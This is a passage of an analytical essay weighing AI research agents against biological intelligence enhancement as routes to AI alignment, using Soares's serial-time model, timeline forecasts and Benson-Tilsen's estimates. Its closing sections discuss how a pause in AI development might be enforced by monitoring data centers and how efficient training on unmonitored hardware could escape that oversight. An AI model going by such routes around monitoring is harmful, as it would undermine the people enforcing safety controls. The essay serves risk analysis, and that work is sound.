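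Some people at the leading companies think such an agreement is possible and desirable. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki also wants outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce such standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that he signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to pace AI development. But he also considers the need for defensive AI systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Kahn calls this reasoning circular because it relies on more powerful AI for protection against powerful AI.

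Even a small effect on the chance of an agreement could outweigh the direct acceleration. Suppose a coordinated slowdown would last five years, and one company's push for a better research agent makes it one percentage point less likely. The expected loss is 1% of 60 months, or about 18 days, which is several times what Christiano estimated for his own work. The push could make an agreement less likely by reducing competitors' trust in the company, or by leaving less time to negotiate and to develop ways to verify compliance. It could also make an agreement more likely if a frightening demonstration persuaded governments to act, and nobody has a good estimate of either effect.

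A slowdown would have to cover more than the most advanced models. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, most of the freed computing power went into experiments on other models. Research could similarly shift between companies if an agreement left some of them out. An agreement among American companies alone would leave Moonshot free to continue, though perhaps more slowly if it depends on distillation. OpenAI suggests that discussions about the pace of AI should include what to do with computing power that comes under new restrictions. Companies could use that computing power for alignment work with existing agents. Leike's reply still holds for that work, because it doesn't depend on anyone building better agents.

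### What the reply leaves unchanged

If research agents will arrive at the same time whatever alignment researchers do, the capabilities externality no longer counts against them in the comparison with biological enhancement. Alignment researchers can then use the agents without making things worse, and anyone funding enhancement has to ask what it would add to a world that already has them.

Even if research agents will be built anyway, biological enhancement might still add better judgment. Someone has to decide whether an agent's safety argument is sound, and inevitability doesn't make that easier. An agent's motives would also remain uncertain, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced people to start out with roughly human ones.

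But if nobody can stop or slow AI development, the case for enhancement also weakens, because enhanced researchers will probably arrive too late, even if the technology that produced them is harmless.

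## What does lost time cost each route?

The argument's third premise is that if research agents bring AGI closer, they won't help alignment enough in the remaining years to make up for the lost time. Nate Soares has made the main case for this. He argues that the scarcest resource in alignment is serial time, the time needed for work that must be done in sequence, which extra researchers can't shorten.

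### Work that more researchers can't speed up

Soares explains this with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Nine hundred of these divide into independent five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them all in five years. Soares considers 1,800 people over ten years more realistic, because he expects only a tenth of them to do the job correctly, and only half the time. The last 100 person-years are four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. Even with all four done in parallel, the project takes at least 25 years.

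If AGI is 26 years away, alignment is ready with a year to spare. But suppose somebody completes all 900 person-years of parallel work and brings AGI two years closer by doing it. That leaves 24 years for the serial pieces, which take 25, so the project fails with nine tenths of the work done. Soares directs this argument at researchers who admit that their work advances capabilities but say it advances alignment more. He thinks they are using up serial time to get more parallel work done, which isn't the bottleneck because, in his model, 36 competent people could do all of it in 25 years.

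Soares counts studies of how existing models behave as mostly parallel, since thousands of people can make observations at once. Serial work includes finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. He doubts that anyone could have arrived at general relativity without a few years of mostly solitary thought. Some fields also had to wait for students who had learned the techniques but weren't attached to the old framing of the problem. If alignment needs three such generational changes, adding researchers won't fit them into five years, and even 25 years seems fast to him.

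These numbers leave exactly one year to spare, so losing two looks worse than it usually would be. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were 15 years away, the project would fail anyway. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year until it arrives. The chance of getting 25 years before then is 0.95^25, or 27.7%. If a project brings every possible arrival date forward by two years, the chance falls to 0.95^27, or 25.0%. Losing two years therefore lowers the chance of success by 2.7 percentage points, or about a tenth. That is a serious loss, but a project could make up for it by also speeding up the serial work.

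### Adding research assistants to the model

Soares's model does not include AI assistants. The following extension, which is not his, illustrates how much they would have to help.

Say that alignment needs *S* serial years and AGI is *T* years away, but building the assistants brings it *d* years closer. The assistants arrive in year *a* and make serial work go *k* times as fast. By then people have done *a* years of the work, which leaves *S* − *a* years of it to fit into *T* − *d* − *a* years of calendar time. Alignment is ready in time only if

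*k* ≥ (*S* − *a*)/(*T* − *d* − *a*)

The table uses Soares's figures of *S* = 25 and *T* = 26 and assumes the assistants arrive in year 20. In the last column, the push for better AI instead brings the assistants forward by as many years as it brings AGI forward.

| Years lost (*d*) | Speed-up needed if assistants arrive in year 20 | Speed-up needed if assistants also arrive *d* years sooner |
|---|---|---|
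| 2 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 6 | No speed-up is enough | 1.83 |

In the middle column, every lost year comes out of the six years when researchers would have had assistants, so the requirement rises steeply. In the last column, researchers keep all six years and lose only time when they would have worked unaided. Bringing AGI closer is therefore much less harmful if good assistants also come sooner. It is most harmful if it shortens the period between the first good assistants and AGI, for example because the company uses the assistants to build AGI.

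### Can AI do the slow thinking faster?

Soares's conclusion depends on *k* being close to 1 for the work that matters. Carlsmith doesn't use this model, but his case for automating alignment research is in effect that *k* has to be large because nothing else will be fast enough. He worries most about a period when AI systems do most capabilities research and each generation quickly builds a better one. Human alignment researchers are slow and scarce by comparison. People working without AI will run out of time unless the problem turns out to need little work or companies hold back for a long time.

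Carlsmith supports careful work on enhancement, and thinks it might even be the better route if the world could hold AI back for long enough. But the technology would take a long time to develop, and the people it produced would still think at biological speed and could not be copied. The only kind of enhanced human labor he knows of without these limits is whole brain emulation, a simulation of a particular human brain on a computer, and he thinks it unwise to count on that.

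Some evidence suggests that AI can do slow thinking in less time. In 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture that had been open for decades, without a new generation of mathematicians having to replace the old one first. At 30 times human speed, which Greenblatt and Stastny consider possible, an AI could do 15 years of serial thought in six months.

People would probably still have to check and absorb some of the results, though. If a fifth of each step stays at human speed and the rest goes 30 times as fast, the whole step goes 1/(0.2 + 0.8/30) times as fast, or about 4.4 times. In the table's middle column, this speedup is enough when the world has lost four years, but not when it has lost five. Slow experiments could limit the speedup in the same way.

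Mathematicians had also already stated the Erdős problem precisely, whereas much of the difficulty in the work Soares has in mind is working out what the problem is. The closest test so far is Epoch AI's, in which agents failed to invent a training method as good as the human one.

A commenter on *FAQ*, an essay about whether AGI will come too soon for enhancement to help, gives a different reason why AI might be slow at deep work. A language model can write quickly, but it acquires deep new skills mainly when developers train a new version. If an alignment problem needs a way of thinking that no current model has, progress may have to wait for one new model after another. This could still be faster than waiting for a new generation of students, because companies release models every few months. But the commenter thinks AI might learn this way for years, and perhaps more slowly than humanity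 does.

Nobody has measured *k* for conceptual research. I would guess it will be well above 1 once agents can do such research at all, because a fast thinker can test and discard many framings in the time a person needs for one. Its size will depend mostly on whether the agents can tell good framings from bad ones without waiting for people.

### How long biological enhancement takes

The most detailed estimates come from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on alignment research, much of it at MIRI, and now works on speeding up reprogenetics. In *New cause area* (2026), he argues that philanthropists should fund this work. A commenter objected that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen replied that 15 to 20 years is possible, since John von Neumann made significant contributions to mathematics at around 20.

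Scientists also have to develop the technology first, which Benson-Tilsen thinks would take five to ten years with good funding. If well-funded development began now, the first enhanced researchers would start work between about 2046 and 2056.

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* argues that our knowledge of the genetics of IQ is already good enough for strong amplification. Scores calculated from a person's DNA explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ. Rounding this down to a ninth gives a correlation of one third between score and IQ. A genome ten standard deviations above average on the score would then raise expected IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. According to the overview, scientists could produce such a genome by editing stem cells or by repeatedly selecting among chromosomes or cells.

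The bottleneck is getting from that cell to a healthy baby. Sperm and eggs carry chemical marks on their DNA that help determine which genes are active in the embryo. A cell grown in a laboratory has different marks, and nobody yet fully understands which ones an embryo needs or how to add them.

Growing human eggs from stem cells would be one way around this, and Smela, a researcher in that field, expected it to take longer. In GBH's *Harvard researchers are working on growing human eggs in a lab* (2023), Smela predicted a first human egg within one or two years but thought that using such eggs for reproduction was probably about 20 years away, and that less than ten would be very surprising. Smela wanted safety studies in several species, including other primates, which take years because scientists have to wait to see whether the young animals develop normally. If reproduction with these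 eggs began in 2043, the children would become researchers between about 2058 and 2063.

Safety concerns could cause an even longer delay. Benson-Tilsen thinks scientists don't need to raise a trial generation to find out whether the method works, because billions of living people already provide data on what the genes do. Another commenter on *FAQ* replies that these data show small effects of single variants, and that combining hundreds of them might have side effects that take decades to measure. If regulators agree and wait to see how the first children turn out, most enhanced researchers will arrive a generation later than Benson-Tilsen estimates.

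Several companies work on embryo selection and related methods, but money meant specifically for large increases in intelligence is also scarce now. *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification* (2026) describes a round in which the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic body, planned to give $2 million to $4 million for human enhancement. Three to seven OpenAI researchers use that much AI in a year at $2,400 each per working day, the median the company reported for October.

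### Would enhancing adults be faster?

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen expects it to take decades as well. A scientist who tries a treatment on a volunteer may wait a year for a single data point. The volunteer may also need years to develop the new ways of thinking that a better brain allows. Practice alone improves scores on intelligence tests, so a higher score may not be due to the treatment. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it makes a person better at philosophy.

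He also doubts that any known method would do enough. Editing genes in an adult brain requires getting the editing machinery into a great many cells, and by then childhood learning periods have ended and many of the relevant genes are no longer active. He puts the optimistic limit at two or three standard deviations. Brain implants at the time of his overview provided fewer than 10,000 connections, while a major effect on problem solving would probably take more than a million. Electrodes also tend to kill neurons where they go in.

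Some readers of *FAQ* think Benson-Tilsen underrates methods for enhancing adults, because researchers would learn from each attempt much sooner than with children. He accepts that advantage and says he would probably join an adult program if it were as large as the Manhattan Project. In the post on the grant round, he wrote that without such a program, he doesn't see anything faster than reprogenetics that seems likely to work.

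In the same extension of Soares's model, how much people who arrive this late could help depends on how long alignment would take without them. If it needs 25 serial years, ordinary researchers will have finished or nearly finished by then, and enhancement adds very little. Enhancement matters if today's researchers would need much longer, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Suppose today's researchers would need 60 years, and enhanced people arrive in year 25 and think three times as productively. The remaining 35 years of work then take about 12, and alignment is ready in year 37 instead of year 60.

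### What a few years are worth

With dates like these, enhancement usually arrives after AGI. Benson-Tilsen argues that speeding it up is still worthwhile. In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), he considers a plan that, once complete, would prevent an AI catastrophe. Completing the plan *n* years sooner lowers the risk by about *f* × *n*, where *f* is the yearly probability of catastrophe around the time the plan would finish. He estimated that each year gained would lower the risk by a third to a half of a percentage point, though he now calls some of the background assumptions questionable.

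More recently he has calculated this using a hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in a year given that it hasn't arrived before. Suppose enhancement would make the world safe in year 50, and extra effort brings that forward to year 40. The benefit is the probability that AGI would have arrived between years 40 and 50. At a hazard rate of 5%, the benefit is 0.95^40 − 0.95^50, or about 5 percentage points. At 10%, AGI has an even chance of arriving within seven years, and the benefit is still about 1 point.

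Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is a large benefit. But if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the world has only a 1.5% chance of reaching year 40 without it. The calculation also assumes that AGI before year 40 means catastrophe and that enhanced people succeed as soon as the plan is complete. Benson-Tilsen finds the first assumption plausible because he thinks alignment is far too hard for today's researchers. If they have a reasonable chance of success, the benefit is smaller.

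Benson-Tilsen points out that if enhancement is the only solution, speeding it up by a year is worth as much as making a pause in AI development last a year longer. By the same reasoning, an AI project that brings AGI a year closer cancels a year of progress on enhancement. Part of the harm from the AI route's capabilities advances therefore falls on the biological route, whose supporters get nothing in return unless the AI agents also speed up their biological research.

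Suppose work on research agents raises the hazard rate for AGI from 5% to 6% a year. The chance of reaching year 25 without AGI falls from about 28% to about 21%, which cuts enhancement's chance of arriving in time by nearly a quarter. In the example where enhanced people finish alignment in year 37, the chance of reaching that year without AGI falls from 15% to 10%.

One safety team is unlikely to have so large an effect. A permanent rise in annual risk from 5% to 6% lowers the chance of reaching year 25 by about as much as bringing AGI five years closer. Bringing it one year closer lowers that chance by 1.4 percentage points, and one week closer by about 0.03. Carlsmith thinks safety researchers shouldn't hold back much for fear of advancing capabilities, because companies already spend so heavily on capabilities that any safety project adds little. These figures support his view for a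 project that brings AGI closer by a week or less, but much less for a company that builds its next research agent a year early and describes it as alignment work.

### What current forecasts imply

A steady 5% or 10% a year is also lower than some forecasters now expect for the near future. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

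These dates have moved quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding, a lesser milestone, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive, then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times by November. METR's study of Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up progress by that much.

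That study was the biggest reason for the new forecast. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated several trends, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One simple extrapolation, which assumes that AI research won't speed up further, still gives 2027. But if more computing power explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, AI is contributing less than the forecast assumes and full automation may be further off.

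If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will overtake the best human researchers before anyone has conceived the first enhanced children. Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody should be so sure of short timelines. He told a reader of *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* that his case depends on not being very confident of AGI within two decades. He thinks current AI got most of its abilities by absorbing what people had already worked out, and that it still falls well short of people at learning from few examples and forming new concepts. That view is harder to maintain now that AI has produced new mathematics, but this doesn't settle how far AI is from doing all the work of a scientist.

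Biological enhancement retains some value when AGI timelines are uncertain. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in the next two years and, if it doesn't, a 5% chance of arriving each year after that. The chance of reaching year 25 without AGI is then about 15%, and finishing in year 40 instead of year 50 raises the chance of success before AGI by about 2.9 percentage points. If the chance of AGI in the next two years is 90%, these figures fall to about 3% and 0.6 points. A funder who thinks short timelines are only likely should value enhancement several times as much as one who is nearly certain of them.

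One more person may also make an unusually large difference to enhancement, because so few people work on it. Benson-Tilsen asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working on speeding up human intelligence amplification. More people can shorten the development stage, but the enhanced children would still take as long to grow up. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares work aimed at early AGI with work aimed at late AGI, and its long timeline puts the full automation of AI research at the end of 2045. If development started today and took five to ten years, the oldest enhanced children would be about 14 by then.

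Short timelines also make the AI route harder. If the superhuman researcher arrives in mid-2027 and AI that outperforms every expert follows within a year, alignment researchers will have a few months to a year with the best assistants. If ten serial years of work remain, the speed-up *k* would have to be 10 for a one-year gap and 20 for a six-month gap. A speed-up that large may be impossible, but it would let researchers finish in time. No speed-up would make enhancement work on this timeline, because the enhanced people wouldn't exist yet.

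So waiting for enhancement makes sense only if there is a long pause or if one expects AGI to be decades away. To have an even chance of reaching year 25 without AGI, the world would have to keep the chance of AGI arriving below about 2.7% a year. When a reader asked Benson-Tilsen whether he was relying on long timelines or a pause, he said both.

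## Is biological enhancement free of the same cost?

Suppose a pause lasts for decades, long enough for enhanced researchers to arrive before AGI. The argument's fourth premise is that the technology used to enhance them does not inherently advance AI. The premise does not cover what enhanced people choose to do, which could still bring AGI closer. It may also hold for only some ways of enhancing the mind.

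### What each method teaches about building minds

In embryo selection, a clinic reads each embryo's DNA, multiplies every relevant variant by its estimated effect, and adds up the results to get a score. In his overview of enhancement methods, Benson-Tilsen notes that people can use such scores to identify which genomes tend to produce more capable brains, but not to build a brain from scratch. A geneticist may know that a variant is associated with a fraction of an IQ point without knowing what it does to a neuron. Gene editing adds knowledge about cells, chromosomes and embryos, which doesn't help anyone train an AI model either. The closest biological enhancement comes to inherently advancing AI capabilities is by creating some extra demand for AI trained on biological data, a kind that Yudkowsky would exempt from a ban.

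Brain implants might also advance AI capabilities. An implant that connects a brain to a computer needs software that does something useful with the brain's signals, and Benson-Tilsen points out that nobody knows how to write it. Anyone who worked it out would have a program that does part of the work of thinking, which an AI company could probably use. He is more hopeful about implants that connect two brains, or distant areas of one brain, and leave the neurons to learn how to use the new connections. Engineers could build those without understanding the signals, though recordings from a million connections might help someone else understand them.

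Some enhancement research is about brains in general. In his post on the SFF grant round, Benson-Tilsen lists both reprogenetics and work on understanding and engineering brains among the areas he would like to see funded. AI developers are more likely to learn something from the work on brains than from reprogenetics.

Whole brain emulation on a computer is the method most at risk of also advancing AI capabilities. Muehlhauser's 2013 list of options included developing accurate emulations before AGI, provided that the work didn't first lead to a dangerous AGI modeled loosely on the brain.

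### Technology coupling

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this kind of problem a technology coupling. Two technologies are coupled if developing one strongly tends to lead to the other, either because the other is a prerequisite or because it is an obvious next step. To emulate a brain, scientists would need detailed maps of its wiring and good models of its small circuits, but they wouldn't have to understand how it thinks. Those maps and models would probably be enough to build what Bostrom calls neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's organization without copying any particular person.

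In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for The Conversation, Bostrom expected work on brain emulation to lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude copy of a mind. He also thought neuromorphic AI might be worse than the AI people would otherwise build. Eth (2017), who compared the safety of the different routes to AGI, adds that neuromorphic AI would be messier than a system designed from the ground up. Someone who promotes emulation as the safest route might therefore get the most dangerous one.

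Research on brains and behavior has contributed to AI before. Artificial neurons came from work on biological neurons, and reinforcement learning came from behaviorist psychology. Developers now use both to build language models.

Even a faithful emulation wouldn't end the danger, because somebody could still build AI afterward. Bostrom therefore counts two risky transitions on this route. If each carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, the total is about 28%, hardly better than a single transition with a 30% risk. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, lists conditions that make emulation look more attractive, including pessimism about people's ability to control AI without help from emulations, and little concern about neuromorphic AI or the second transition.

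Emulation also has a great advantage in speed. Bostrom imagines a project six months ahead of its rivals whose emulations run 100,000 times as fast as a brain, giving them 50,000 subjective years to work on AI safety before anyone catches up. But emulations are fast because they are software, which also means a company could copy them and put the copies to work on capabilities. Benson-Tilsen, who is otherwise keen on enhancement, warns that even partial success at emulation could be a major advance toward AGI, and that an emulation's size is not limited by a skull.

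AI companies have made a lot of progress since 2014 without brain scans, so this coupling probably matters less to them now than it would have then. It could matter more during a pause in AI development. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a child learns to talk from far fewer words than are used to train a language model. If brain research showed developers how to train models that efficiently, they would need few chips, and governments that enforced the pause by monitoring data centers might not detect the training.

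On a narrow reading, the fourth premise fails for emulation and is doubtful for implants that rely on a computer for part of the thinking. It holds for reprogenetics, the method Benson-Tilsen considers most likely to work. The rest of the cost comes from what people do.

### Who would get the technology

Enhancement would favor alignment by a wide margin if it were available only to alignment researchers. Muehlhauser considered keeping the technology secret and reserving it for researchers working on friendly AI and perhaps their supporters. He thought this would be very hard unless the technique had a drawback that only very dedicated people would accept, such as a 10% chance of cancer.

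In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen lists every reason he can think of why human intelligence amplification (HIA) might increase the risk from AGI. He doesn't believe all of them, but some give him pause. He assumes that anyone can have enhancement, because he thinks restricting it to people of good character would be impractical, morally fraught, and a cause of justified conflict. This applies especially to reprogenetics, because clinics already use embryo screening to reduce disease risk, and the public has a strong interest in equal access to that. Open access is also the stricter test, because future capabilities researchers could be enhanced too. If enhancement lowers the risk even then, the case for it doesn't depend on controlling who gets it.

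### Would faster research in general be harmful?

Enhancement open to all would speed up research of every kind, including AI research. Muehlhauser considered this the most important point, along with his worry that the field lacked philosophical skill. He leaned toward the view that worlds with slower economic growth have a better chance of building friendly AI. This saddened him, and he wrote that he had once welcomed good economic news before remembering that it was bad by his own reasoning.

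Enhancement could have a large effect on growth if many people use it. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the economist Garett Jones for the view that IQ matters only modestly for a person's income but much more for a nation's success, because clever people make those around them more productive. If Jones is right, the increase in customers' salaries would understate a clinic's effect on the economy.

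Bostrom is less worried about acceleration. He observes that if an intervention sped up everything, events would happen in the same order and only the dates would change. He also distinguishes dangers that grow with time, such as an asteroid strike, from dangers that come with a particular step no matter how fast it is taken, such as crossing a minefield. Building superintelligence is the second kind, and its risk depends mainly on how well people have prepared. If AGI comes sooner only because people are thinking better, they will have done as much alignment work by then as they would have otherwise, and more capable people will be in charge.

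This works only for preparation that consists of thinking. Bostrom's own counterexample is a future weapon that gives every later war a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity. Nations might need generations to learn to live in peace, however clever their citizens were, and enhancement would then only make the weapon arrive sooner. He thinks alignment is different because it depends more on foresight and theory than on experience.

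But those who want enhanced researchers to solve alignment also want a pause to give them time, and a pause depends on institutions. Benson-Tilsen sees this as a real difficulty because someone has to explain the danger to officials and the public, they need time to absorb it, and governments then have to negotiate. Almost everyone involved will have been born too early to benefit from enhancement, so AI researchers might speed up while their regulators don't. He compares this to tax evasion and media piracy, where enforcement can fail suddenly once evaders get far enough ahead.

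### Would capabilities research gain more than alignment?

As with research agents, speeding up alignment and capabilities equally isn't enough if alignment is behind. Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons why enhancement might help capabilities more.

Benson-Tilsen worries most about theoretical AI research. Most recent progress came from scaling up methods already known to work, which takes money and chips as well as talent. Theoretical researchers look for new ideas and can work with ordinary computers. Extra brainpower should help them most, because they are limited mainly by a lack of difficult ideas. He thinks that in the long run their work is what brings AGI closer, and that it is much harder to regulate because there is no large data center to inspect. It may also appeal to very intelligent people, if they tend to like ambitious technical puzzles they can work on alone.

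He also argues that each clever person adds less to alignment than to capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can combine a new training method with many existing models and datasets, whereas alignment researchers more often discover a new constraint on possible solutions. Benson-Tilsen compares them to mathematicians working on P versus NP, who have proved that whole families of proof strategies can't succeed. A newcomer who doesn't understand those results will probably waste years on a strategy already ruled out. Alignment also depends heavily on patience, humility and the ability to find flaws in one's own reasoning, which IQ measures poorly.

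He thinks alignment benefits mostly from extremely intelligent people, while capabilities research can also use a larger number of fairly intelligent ones. Modest, widespread enhancement is more favorable to alignment than this suggests, because even a small general increase in intelligence adds proportionally more people at the top. If IQ follows a bell curve and the average rises by 5 points, there will be about 1.6 times as many people above 115, 2.8 times as many above 145, and 3.9 times as many above 160.

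How much each field gains then depends on which careers these people choose. Suppose that when they start work, 3,000 people work on alignment and 90,000 on capabilities, and that each newcomer does the work of the same number of ordinary researchers in either field. Both fields' research capacity grows by the same proportion if 3.2% of the newcomers choose alignment and the rest choose capabilities, because 3.2% is alignment's existing share of researchers. If each newcomer adds only half as much to alignment as to capabilities, just over 6% must choose alignment to keep the proportional gains equal.

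These thresholds are low because the alignment field is so small. If 1,000 newcomers each do the work of ten people and 100 of them choose alignment while the rest choose capabilities, alignment's effective workforce grows by a third and capabilities' by a tenth. If progress speeds up in proportion, and alignment was 36 years away and AGI 30, both would now be about 27 years away. So enhancement could help alignment relative to capabilities even if nine in ten newcomers worked on capabilities. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what share of newcomers would choose alignment.

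### Do intelligent people work on the danger?

In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai supposed that his own IQ was 145, which would leave about 11 million people smarter than he is. He wrote that almost none of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. Ten years earlier, one could have said they had never thought about AI, but that explanation no longer holds. Dai, who favors enhancement together with a pause, concluded that this should make people less enthusiastic about enhancement. Strategic competence, which includes noticing which problems matter most, seems to have surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Enhancement might then create harder problems without fixing humanity's main weakness.

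Other estimates in the discussion put the number of people with IQs above 145 between about 1 million and 7.5 million, but a low rate of interest in AI safety would be just as striking at 1 million. The comparison with everyone else is more important. If 3,000 people work on AI safety and only a tenth of them have IQs above 145, that is 300 out of 11 million, against 2,700 out of the other 8 billion. People above 145 would still be about 80 times as likely to do this work, so IQ could correlate strongly with working on AI safety even if "almost none" of them do it.

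A similar calculation would show that very intelligent people are also much more likely than others to work on capabilities. We therefore can't infer from Dai's observation whether enhancement would help alignment or capabilities more, but the observation is evidence against assuming that intelligent people will recognize the danger and act on it.

Benson-Tilsen replied that the question most likely to change his mind was probably how strategic competence would look in a world with many enhanced people. He still expects to conclude that enhancement is very valuable, but he also sees great value in good parenting, other desirable traits and a healthy intellectual culture for the children to grow up in. Wisdom may be easier to teach than to select for, since nobody has a test for it that geneticists could use.

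### Three reasons to expect a net benefit

In his earlier essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement lowers the risk, partly because good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. For example, anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, what to do next and how to care for the patient afterward. Bostrom likewise expects trial and error to help much more with developing AI than with controlling it, so control depends more on insight.

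This is a good answer where capabilities research consists of scaling and testing. It is weaker for the theoretical research that worries Benson-Tilsen in his second essay, because inventing a new kind of learning algorithm also takes rare ideas. For that research, his argument requires alignment to depend on rare ideas even more than capabilities work does, which is plausible but not obvious.

Muehlhauser doubted that alignment needed anyone smarter than the people already available. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could solve it in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and weren't racing anyone. If they failed, he expected the cause to be a lack of rationality or philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that either improves much above an IQ of about 140. One reader replied that it matters more how often a team is right when it believes it has succeeded. Yudkowsky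 and Soares want enhanced researchers for a similar reason, which holds despite Muehlhauser's doubt only if such people are better at catching their own mistakes.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that smarter leaders of AI research would see the danger. He points out that most of them don't want to die, and that intelligent people can find a distant threat vivid. For example, someone who understands exponential growth becomes afraid after the first thousand cases of a new disease. He accepts that people can talk themselves out of inconvenient beliefs, but thinks this is harder when the threat feels concrete. He adds that capabilities researchers would struggle to keep up their morale if many obviously abler people told them to stop.

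The behavior of today's leaders suggests that seeing the danger isn't enough to stop AI development. Leike and Pachocki both saw dangers in advancing AI, yet OpenAI, with competitors close behind, kept building research agents. Understanding could still make an agreement easier to reach, but the people who understand best may lack the power to make one. The essay on intelligence and power attributes power mainly to authority and trust, which enhanced people would have to earn like everyone else.

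Benson-Tilsen also argues that abundance would weaken the motive for building AGI. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and making energy cheap, people would have less reason to gamble on a machine that might do the same. A commenter on *New cause area* objected that companies are building AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper and more controllable than any genius and to arrive much sooner, not because they fear a shortage of clever people. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was thinking of people who object to a global ban because AI might cure cancer, since enhancement offers them another way to get the cure.

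That answer makes sense politically, and it could help before any enhanced child grows up, since even a credible prospect of enhancement gives supporters of a ban something to offer. But it does little to change a company's incentives. A machine that works for a few dollars a day would be profitable even in a world full of brilliant people, and a richer world could afford more chips.

### How much of the difference remains?

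A company that owns a research agent can run ten thousand copies of it at once and reassign them all within a day. No one can copy an enhanced person, producing another takes about two decades, and each can refuse the work or resign. These differences limit how quickly enhancement could shift the balance toward capabilities. They also mean that a philanthropist who funds the technology can't assign anyone to alignment.

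The difference applies to researchers but not to their discoveries. If one enhanced theorist found a way to train a model on a hundredth of the usual data and published it, every AI company could use it within months. So over several decades, the advantage of reprogenetics over research agents is mostly in the size and timing of its effects on AI, which would start late and grow slowly. Society could see what the first few thousand enhanced adults did before there were millions, and if most of them went into capabilities research, governments and schools would have time to respond.

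The prospect of biological enhancement could speed up AI development decades before anyone benefits from the enhancement. Benson-Tilsen worries that AI companies would hurry to finish AGI before enhanced people could replace or stop them, and that a government might speed up its AI program if a rival were enhancing its citizens and keeping the technology to itself. A convincing announcement might be enough to start such a race. Sharing the technology would remove the government's reason to hurry, but not the companies'.

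Biological enhancement would need a long pause in AI development to have time to work, and its side effects would be hard to control during that pause. The pause would probably rely on limiting large training runs, but enhanced capabilities researchers would do the most harm through theoretical work that doesn't need them. The more of these researchers there are, the more likely one is to find a way to build AGI on unmonitored hardware. The pause would therefore also have to cover dangerous research on ordinary computers, and nobody has shown how to enforce that.
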